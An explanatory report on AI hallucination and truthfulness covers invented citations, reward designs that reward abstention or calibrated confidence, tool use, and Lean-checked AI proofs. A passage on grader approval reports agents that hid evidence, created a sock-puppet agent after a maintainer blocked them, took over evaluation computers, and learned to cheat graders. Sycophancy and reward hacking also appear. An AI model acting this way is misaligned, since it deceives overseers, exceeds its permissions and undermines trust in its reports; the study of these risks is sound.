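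Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale. Infobae reports that a survey published in May 2026 found almost 147,000 references to works that don't exist, with invented authors and titles. The references were spread over thousands of publications rather than concentrated in a few dubious ones, and were most common in the fields where AI use had grown fastest. Neither preprint servers nor peer reviewers had caught them.

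The share of references that did not exist depends on how many the survey checked. It would be about 1.5% if the survey checked 10 million and about 0.15% if it checked 100 million. People still write most references in scientific papers, so the hallucination rate for references written by models must be higher than the overall share, perhaps much higher.

The results also need to be compared with earlier years, because authors misspelled titles and copied faulty references from each other long before ChatGPT, and a search for missing works would find some of those mistakes. A sharp rise after 2022, in the same fields that adopted AI, would be convincing evidence that models caused most of the increase. It wouldn't identify which models, because a reference in a finished paper doesn't show whether it came from a free chatbot in 2023 or a leading model in 2026, or whether the model had search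 turned on.

Counting only nonexistent references also misses a more common error, in which the source is real but doesn't support the claim. HalluHard measured both. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 without search had an error rate of 38.6% for whether its references existed and 83.9% for whether their content supported its claims. With search, the rates fell to 7% and 29.5%. A count of nonexistent references would therefore miss many of the errors that remained with search.

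### Errors that survive editing

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe, came out in May 2026. Rosenbaum interviewed Marcus, among others, for it. Within a week, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that the book contained quotations invented by AI. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) says 26 quotations did not hold up. The book attributed one of them to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it.

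Rosenbaum maintains that he wrote the book himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language, a use he had disclosed in the acknowledgements. The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Early on, he and his editors caught web addresses that led nowhere and quotations with no source. He believes the AI later "fixed" some genuine quotations by rewriting them, and that the errors survived because they read well. He accepts responsibility for not catching them.

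Like the other counts, the 26 errors can't be turned into a rate, because there is no total to divide them by. The book has more than 400 citations, but the errors were in quotations, so that number can't serve as the total. Some of the 26 may also have been ordinary human mistakes. As a case study, though, the book shows how errors get past people who are looking for them, which test scores can't show.

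Editing removes obvious errors more easily than plausible ones, so a model that makes fewer errors can still leave more of them in print. In an invented example, a model's draft contains 90 obvious errors and 10 plausible ones. If editors catch 95% of the obvious errors and 30% of the plausible ones, about 11 or 12 survive. A better model might make only 30 errors, 10 obvious and 20 plausible, but the same editors would leave 14 or 15. People may also check less carefully once they have seen a system be right many times.

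If use grows faster than the error rate falls, the number of incidents can also rise, even if scaling optimists are right that the models are improving. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, estimates that about 1.8 billion people used AI in 2025, 550 to 600 million of them daily.

Storchan adds that people can't check every claim as models take on longer and more complex tasks, so a system that can't verify its own work can't be fully reliable. Marcus would agree. The test results and the incidents are compatible. Tests with a fixed set of questions can show whether a model makes fewer errors than its predecessor, and since late 2025 the best models have made far fewer. But whether users end up believing fewer falsehoods also depends on how much they ask, what they check and how easy the remaining errors are to spot.

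## Training models to be right or to admit ignorance

The falling error rates of released models are only indirect evidence that feedback works. Researchers who train small open models can change the reward and keep everything else the same. Several teams have done this since 2025, and their results test the optimists' claim that feedback can make a model's output track the truth.

### What the rewards measure

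Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that helped turn base models into chatbots, relies on the fact that people can often recognise a good answer without being able to define one. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains that comparisons between answers turn these judgments into a training signal. The method has three steps:

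1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

Suppose a user asks what pet Gary Marcus has. One answer is "a chicken named Henrietta", and the other is that the model has no information. If 70% of raters prefer the chicken answer because they can't check it, the usual formula gives a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the two scores. With β at 0.5, the opening section's formula for post-training then multiplies the odds of the chicken answer by exp(0.85/0.5), or about 5.4. A model that gave both answers equally often before training would now name the chicken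 about 84% of the time. Training has exaggerated the raters' preference without anyone checking whether the answer is true.

Raters sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, which encourages flattery, or sycophancy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that shared a user's mistake over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check.

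A confident manner also makes an answer more persuasive. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measured commitment, meaning how strongly a model stands behind an answer and would defend it if challenged. When readers compared two deceptive answers, they said they would be more likely to follow the more committed one 78% of the time. Training on preferences made the model more committed, although the training data contained no statements of confidence or instructions to deceive. On one test, the share of deceptive answers that showed high commitment rose from 5% to 40%, while the model's reported belief in them hardly changed. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the confidence models state.

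Developers can replace the rater with an automatic fact check. A program splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each, and sets the reward to the share of claims that the evidence supports. This reward depends on the quality of the sources, and it favours short answers. An answer with 19 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.95, while an answer with a single supported claim scores 1. Developers can add a reward for detail, but then the model may pad its answers.

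For mathematics, programming and quiz questions, a program can reward a model after checking its final answer against an answer key or running its code. Flattery doesn't increase this reward. But if the program marks answers only as right or wrong, it encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argued that tests do.

### Giving "I don't know" its own reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained it with a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model responds to the same question several times. Training makes a response more probable if its reward is above the average for those responses and less probable if it is below.

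Suppose a model attempts a question eight times. The table shows how far each kind of response is above or below the average.

| Eight attempts | Reward for right / "I don't know" / wrong | Average reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 2 "I don't know", 4 wrong | 1 / −1 / −1 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 right, 2 "I don't know", 4 wrong | 1 / 0 / −1 | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
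| 5 right, 2 "I don't know", 1 wrong | 1 / 0 / −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

With only two levels of reward, training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer. With a third level for abstaining, halfway between the other two, training encourages abstention when the model has less than a 50% chance of being right and discourages it when the chance is higher. The model's other attempts at the same question show how often it is right, so nobody has to tell it which facts it knows.

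Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested it on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages over all four sets when the model answered from memory:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning on the correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
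| Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The two-level reward raised the number of right answers, but only by making the model answer everything, and its answers were no more likely to be right than before. The three-level reward cut wrong answers by more than half and right answers by about one per hundred questions. If the model had abstained at random, the last column would have stayed at 38%, so the model had learned which answers to withhold. With Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but right answers fell further than with the first model, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

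When the researchers gave Llama relevant documents along with the CRAG questions, the three-level reward reduced wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%.

The habit also carried over to school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. On these, the three-level reward reduced wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7% and slightly increased right ones. A simpler method did much worse on these problems. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and fine-tuned a model to write "I don't know" where none was right. That model then declined 91.3% of the mathematics problems, including most of those it could solve before the training, and its share of correct answers fell from 83% to 2.4%.

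Even the three-level reward left serious errors on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets, whose questions require combining several facts. Without documents, Llama got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong. The researchers' measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Llama would have scored higher by declining every question.

The reward for abstaining also affects the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and giving right ones. On CRAG with documents, raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but the model declined about a third of the questions and right answers fell by about six points. A penalty of 0.5 for abstaining increased wrong answers to 26.9% and raised accuracy by only one point.

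Other researchers have found the method less stable. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed three-level rewards can lead a model to abstain on everything. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, so training has nothing to compare and the model stops learning. *KARL* avoids this by first rewarding the model for exploring what it can answer, then training it to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives agents that search for information a larger reward for declining harder questions. Declining earns 0.2 when an agent has an estimated 80% chance of success, so it does better to try, and 0.9 when its chance is 10%.

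### Teaching facts the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning on correct answers made Llama less accurate, as the second row of the table shows, and eliminated abstention. Wei and colleagues suspect that the training answers included facts the model didn't know. If a model has no information about a mayor's birthday, training it to write the right date also trains it to guess, and it can then guess the birthdays of other mayors.

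Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this explanation more directly in 2024. They fine-tuned a Google model on question sets with different proportions of facts it did not already know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and the more of them it learned, the more often it gave wrong answers about facts it had previously known. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage.

This counts against the idea that developers can fix errors by adding the missing facts one at a time. It doesn't show that all later training is harmful, because *TruthRL* rewards only answers that the model itself produced. A model that never produces the right date can't earn a reward for it, but it can earn one for declining to answer.

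The form of the training answers also affects accuracy. The model that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on short correct answers solved 16.3% of the school mathematics problems, while a version fine-tuned on its own written reasoning about the same questions solved 79.5%. The first model had probably learned to answer without working through the problem.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Abstention forces a choice between answering and declining, though a user may prefer an answer with an honest estimate of its reliability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write an answer followed by a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

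c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer given with 0.8 confidence scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 points. A wrong answer scores −0.64 at the same confidence and −0.04 at 0.2 confidence.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p. The average penalty is then p(1 − p), which leaves an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

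With the wrong penalty, this training would reward deliberate wrong answers. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0, scores 0 points. An attempt with a 30% chance of success and a stated confidence of 30% scores 0.09 on average under the Brier penalty, so the model does better by trying. Under log loss, the same attempt averages about −0.31, and the model would do better to write nonsense and state a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone creates the same loophole.

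The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with several paragraphs of text. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error |
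|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Training the model to state accurate confidence lowered its accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. On the other sets, which covered subjects such as mathematics, science and trivia, its calibration error was less than half that of the model rewarded only for right answers, but still large. It ranked its answers by confidence almost as well on these sets as on HotpotQA. The AUROC, the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, was 0.68 on them and 0.69 on HotpotQA. The stated percentages were unreliable on new subjects, so a user who relied on them to decide when to trust an answer would need to recalibrate them for each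 subject.

The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. The model rewarded only for right answers had a calibration error of 37 points on HotpotQA, which fell to 34 when the researchers asked it to analyse its uncertainty. The model trained on both rewards had an error of 9 points even when they told it to skip the analysis.

The model's confidences were still inconsistent. When the researchers sampled several answers to a question with only one right answer, its confidences in the different answers should have added up to no more than 100%. The total stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other subjects.

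In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to answer or abstain according to an accuracy target stated in the prompt. They used the reward that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, in which the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 when the target is 50% and 9 when it is 90%.

Earlier researchers had tried this reward and found that the model ignored the target. He and colleagues traced this to a step in GRPO that divides each response's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses in a group are wrong and the other half are "I don't know", abstention is 0.5 points above average at the lower target and 4.5 points above average at the higher one. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both figures 1, so the target no longer affects the training. He and colleagues removed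 the division, then gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets so that the large penalties didn't overwhelm everything else.

With these changes, raising the accuracy target from 10% to 90% made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model decline about 49% of questions instead of 19% on eight tests in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Per hundred questions, wrong answers fell from roughly 26 to 10, but right answers also fell, from roughly 55 to 41.

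These experiments support the optimists by showing that training can connect a model's output to a signal of its own reliability, and that the connection partly holds when the subject changes. Llama had some of that signal before the extra training, since it already made fewer errors on CRAG when Wei and colleagues took the most common of several responses. Feedback taught the models to use information they had, but it didn't give them a way to check a claim against the world.

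### Truth or the grader's approval

Every reward in these experiments came from a grader, so the models may have learned to predict what the grader would accept instead of what is true. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact match. If the answer key contains "New York City", a model that writes "NYC" is marked wrong. The confidence that earns the most reward on average is therefore the chance of matching the key, which is usually close to the chance of being right but not identical.

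Wei and colleagues checked for one version of this problem by having three different language models judge the answers to CRAG. The three judges' estimates of the share of wrong answers were 19.4%, 20.2% and 18.2%, so the improvement did not depend on a single judge. This check would not catch a mistake shared by all three judges or an error in the reference answers.

Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF and a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the gap between scoring well and actually helping could become dangerous. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The introduction to Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises his argument that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people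 to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example from the lectures. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the software and argued that the request was reasonable. In another incident, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers that ran their evaluation.

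The agents' lies are relevant to the forecast of a takeover because they are unlikely to have come from ignorance, though the forecast depends on much more than whether chatbots tell the truth. An agent that invents a supporter has to keep track of what really happened in order to hide it. Better knowledge would not make such lies rarer, and it might make them more convincing.

Optimists can reply that developers will improve the graders, and Christiano partly agrees. According to the summary of Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. In *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he told BetaKit that RLHF is extremely difficult to scale and will probably break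 down at some point. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, shares much of his concern but lists ways a model that pursued its score might stop short of disaster, such as being satisfied once it had the reward or holding back because of the risks.

Optimists have a stronger reply for short factual questions. Grading against an answer key makes it hard for a model to score well just by sounding convincing, and the habits learned from one set of questions carried over to others. The reply is weaker for long reports, biographies and research, which have no answer key, so a rater may have to judge them by how convincing they sound. Developers would need to show that a model trained on questions with answer keys remains truthful on work without them.

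Ordinary test scores can't separate a model that tracks the truth from one that tracks what the grader approves, because a good grader nearly always approves true answers. An experiment to separate them would need questions that the grader gets wrong in a way the model can predict. For instance, Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and back to Astana in 2022, so an answer key from 2020 is out of date on that question but still right about most capitals.

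Researchers could train a model on questions about current facts, with a note in each prompt that answers will be graded against an answer key from 2020. They would leave out every fact that had changed since then, so the reward would never favour a falsehood. After training, they would ask for the current name of Kazakhstan's capital, with the same note. A model that had learned to give true answers would write "Astana", while one that had learned to predict the key would write "Nur-Sultan", the city's name in 2020.

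The researchers would also have to ask the question without the note, to confirm that the model knew the current name, and ask both versions before training as well as after. Suppose they did this with several hundred facts that had changed. If the note produced outdated answers 5% of the time before training and 40% afterwards, the reward had taught the model to predict the grader. If the figure stayed at 5%, the model would have passed a test that a model trained only to please this kind of grader should fail. A probe could also show whether a model that wrote "Nur-Sultan" still represented "Astana" as the true answer. If it did, its developers would need to change what they reward, because teaching the model more facts would not help.

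## Adding an outside checker or replacing next-token prediction

Better rewards don't change a model's design, so after training it still answers from its parameters, and no other component tests what it writes. Developers can change this by connecting the model to a search engine, a programming environment or a proof checker. Some researchers want to replace next-token prediction instead. In 2026, language models whose work a proof checker could test settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Marcus and the scaling optimists can both cite these results in support of their views.

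### How tools enter the loop

A language model can't open a web page or run a program by itself, so developers train it to write requests, such as a search query or a few lines of code, in a fixed format. A conventional program detects each request, carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. If a user asks for 48,317 × 9,026, the model can write a one-line program to multiply them, and the conventional program will run it and add the product, 436,109,242, to the text before the model answers.

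The model still produces one token at a time, but part of the text it continues now depends on something outside its parameters, such as a page published after its training.

Several tests have compared the same model with and without a tool. In this table, a failure is a question the model did not answer correctly, except on HalluHard, where it is a hallucination. OpenAI published the figures for its own models on SimpleQA and the mathematics competition AIME in early 2025.

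| Model | Test | Tool | Failures without it | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | AIME 2025 | Python | 11.1% | 1.6% |
| o4-mini | AIME 2025 | Python | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | web search | 62% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | HalluHard | web search | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | HalluHard | web search | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Running code nearly eliminated the failures on AIME, because a computer does arithmetic correctly whenever the program is right. Search worked well on SimpleQA, whose short answers are usually online, though OpenAI had also specially trained the tested version of GPT-4o for search. Search helped much less on HalluHard, where answers are longer and more detailed.

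A program can also carry out steps that a model performs unreliably. In 2025, Apple researchers found that reasoning models could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when it had few discs but not when it had many. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The puzzle takes 2^n − 1 moves with n discs, so ten discs take 1,023. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake only 36% of the time, whereas a program of a few lines would make every move correctly.

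In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a similar robotics result from Tufts University. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi 95% of the time, while the best purely neural system solved it 34% of the time. On a four-block version, which neither kind of system had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems never did. The hybrid also differed from the neural systems in ways other than the planner, so the gap doesn't measure what a planner would add to a given network. The Tower of Hanoi also suits a planner unusually well because its rules are few and exact.

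### Errors that survive a search

Search still relies on the model to write a good query, choose a page, read it correctly and report what it contains. If each step goes right 95% of the time, all four go right only about 81% of the time. Google's AI Overviews failed at the reading step when they contradicted pages they had found, as in the case of Yo-Yo Ma.

A tool that searches for sources can also accept a false assumption in a question. Magesh and colleagues asked a commercial legal research tool why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but the tool gave a reason for her dissent, much as ChatGPT said Marcus had a pet chicken when asked about his pet.

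A conventional program could catch some of these errors by searching each cited page for the words a model has put in quotation marks and rejecting the answer if they aren't there. This would stop invented quotations like those in Rosenbaum's book, but not genuine quotations attached to claims they don't support. Judging support requires understanding both texts, so developers usually give that job to another language model, which can also misread them.

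### How Lean checks a proof

In mathematics, a conventional program can check an entire argument. The best known is Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software. In Lean, a proof is an expression that the computer can check the same way it checks that a program doesn't add a number to a date.

Take three statements, P, Q and R. Suppose we want to prove that if P implies Q, and Q implies R, then P implies R. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, uses this as an exercise. A proof can go as follows:

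1. Assume that P implies Q and call this assumption f. Assume that Q implies R and call it g. Assume P and call it p. The goal is now to prove R.
2. Apply g. Since Q implies R, the goal becomes Q.
3. Apply f. Since P implies Q, the goal becomes P.
4. Use p, which is exactly what remains.

The proof is the expression g(f(p)). Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, starts with p, which is a proof of P. It confirms that f turns a proof of P into a proof of Q, and then that g turns a proof of Q into a proof of R. The kernel would reject f(g(p)), because g needs a proof of Q and p is a proof of P.

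A language model can write these steps one at a time. After each step, Lean returns either the new goal or an error, and a search program uses the result to choose what to try next. The model and the search program don't need to be reliable, because the kernel, which has only a couple of thousand lines of code, checks the finished proof again.

This feedback makes mistakes much less damaging. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without a checker, it would write a correct proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If Lean rejects every wrong step and the model tries again, it needs about 111 steps on average. But Lean tests only whether a step is valid, not whether it brings the model closer to a proof. Lean's kernel would stop a program that typed at random from proving a false theorem, but the program would almost never prove an interesting true one.

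The kernel also doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. Someone might write it in Lean for all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Lean would accept this version as a meaningful statement, but nobody could prove it, because it is false when a, b and c are all 0. If a mistake instead made the theorem too easy, Lean could accept a valid proof of something other than the intended theorem.

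### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers in 1859. Aaronson explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, under the hypothesis, the number of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln x chance of being prime. That rule predicts about 78,627 primes up to a million, and the actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis limits how large such differences can become.

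On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

- The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
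- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

Using several checkers matters because Lean's kernel has had bugs, some of which allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs to prove something false. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The volunteers ran the checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the Lean files couldn't interfere.

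If errors accumulate as LeCun argues, producing a text of this length would seem hopeless. A model that made one fatal error per million lines and couldn't find its errors would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of writing 17 million lines without one. A checker changes the calculation because it locates each error, so the model has to repair only that part.

OpenAI's release in October included work that no checker had tested. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company posted 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems on 6 October and withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s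 AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations.

The withdrawals alone are weak evidence for the value of Lean, because they all stem from a single error. Since 55% of the manuscripts had no code, an error placed at random was more likely than not to land in one of those. Aaronson's wider observation is stronger evidence. As of 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been wrong. Lean's design also gives a reason to expect this, since a sign error that breaks a step stops the proof from compiling.

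Lean code guarantees only the statements it contains, though. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same manuscript. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found a different mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the motion of fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, but not the one in the paper.

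The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted one counterexample, while the accompanying papers claim infinitely many. In each case, readers who want to rely on the checker have to find out which statement it checked.

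### The network, the checker and the guide

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought many people had misread it. He argues that it depended on three things besides the language model: months of guidance from Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician; checking by Lean, a symbolic system; and Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people wrote over several years. Marcus says that most fields have nothing like Lean or Mathlib. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, an astonishing feat that did not generalise to much else.

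Optimists can reply that Lean checked the argument but did not find it. Lean, Mathlib and expert mathematicians had been available for years without producing a proof, and the new ingredient was the network. Alpöge's letter, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supports this. He says he had Claude combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guided it to the right analogous case, after which it "far outpaced" him. For example, to estimate a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude proposed a length-√X chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians. The suggestion also counts against Marcus's remark that the proof had not, as far as he had heard, introduced new techniques.

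The network's role in finding the proof doesn't show whether it can track truth alone, because models also produce convincing arguments that are wrong. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predicted that it would settle about 62% of the open problems it chose, but it settled about 10%. Lean would have rejected Claude's proof if any step had been invalid, so the network and checker together track mathematical truth much more reliably than the network alone. The checker was essential to that reliability, as Marcus argues, but the optimists are right that a next-token predictor supplied ideas no checker could have.

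Marcus's point about the library is becoming weaker, because language models can now do much of the labour he credits to people. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis added 17 million lines to the two million in Mathlib. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI agents at the company Axiom Math turned the 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean.

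People still have to judge whether the new definitions mean what they should. When Axiom's agents formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, the statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the complicated ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the agents managed to prove the theorem with them.

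### How much guidance the models needed

Marcus thinks that current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge, and he may be right. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, also thought Alpöge had played a central part, and compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. But Alpöge did not fully understand the proof, and in the same report Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous that he had released it anyway. Alpöge's guidance therefore helped the model find the proof, but Lean established that it was correct.

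A result from the previous month shows that models can make major discoveries without such guidance. The task in a 3-SAT puzzle is to find out whether n on-off switches can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that the time any algorithm needs must grow like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, so a better algorithm could slow the exponential growth but not eliminate it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

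An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Anthropic's staff then helped improve the presentation. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found an algorithm on the same day. More than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger one, so the problem was important and well known to experts.

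This refutes the general claim that current AI needs an expert guide for research of this kind, though people still chose the problem and trained the model. It doesn't refute Marcus's point about checkers, because both companies used Lean to verify their results. The checks had the usual limits. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than the one in its paper, though it is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. At Anthropic, AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and the company relied on AI models to compare it with the printed proof.

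A network made an earlier discovery about the Riemann zeta function, the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis, before Lean checked it. Anthropic says the result was a by-product of a request from its staff. Claude wrote up its findings and recommended that a number theorist check them. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work while Claude and another employee produced the Lean version. Lean was used here only to check the result, whereas a system that checks every step with Lean also uses it to guide the work.

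### Fields without a proof checker

Marcus's strongest point is that few other fields have anything like Lean. He quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who observed that proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone "correctly figure out a corporate tax return". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* also raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Leading models still give wrong answers on factual tests such as AA-Omniscience, which supports this caution.

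Formal checking has some uses outside pure mathematics. Mehta mentions that engineers use it to confirm that chip designs work, and that French researchers have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Tax rules could be treated similarly, at least where they are precise. A checker could then confirm that the calculations in a company's tax return follow the rules, but not that the company earned what it reported. Someone would have to check that against invoices and bank records.

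The same limit applies to any claim about the world. Mathematics is unusual because Lean can check a proof without outside data, by verifying that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Harry Shearer's birthplace can't be derived from mathematical axioms, so a checker for biographies would need a record of where people were born, and that record would be only as accurate as its sources.

### Whether Claude Code is neurosymbolic

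Marcus sees more general support for his view in programming agents. Claude Code consists of a language model and a harness, the conventional software that gives the model tools and controls what it may do. Marcus bases his argument on the harness, whose source code Anthropic accidentally published on 31 March 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he writes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He groups it with ChatGPT's Code Interpreter and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, because he argues that symbolic AI does an important part of the work in any system that calls code.

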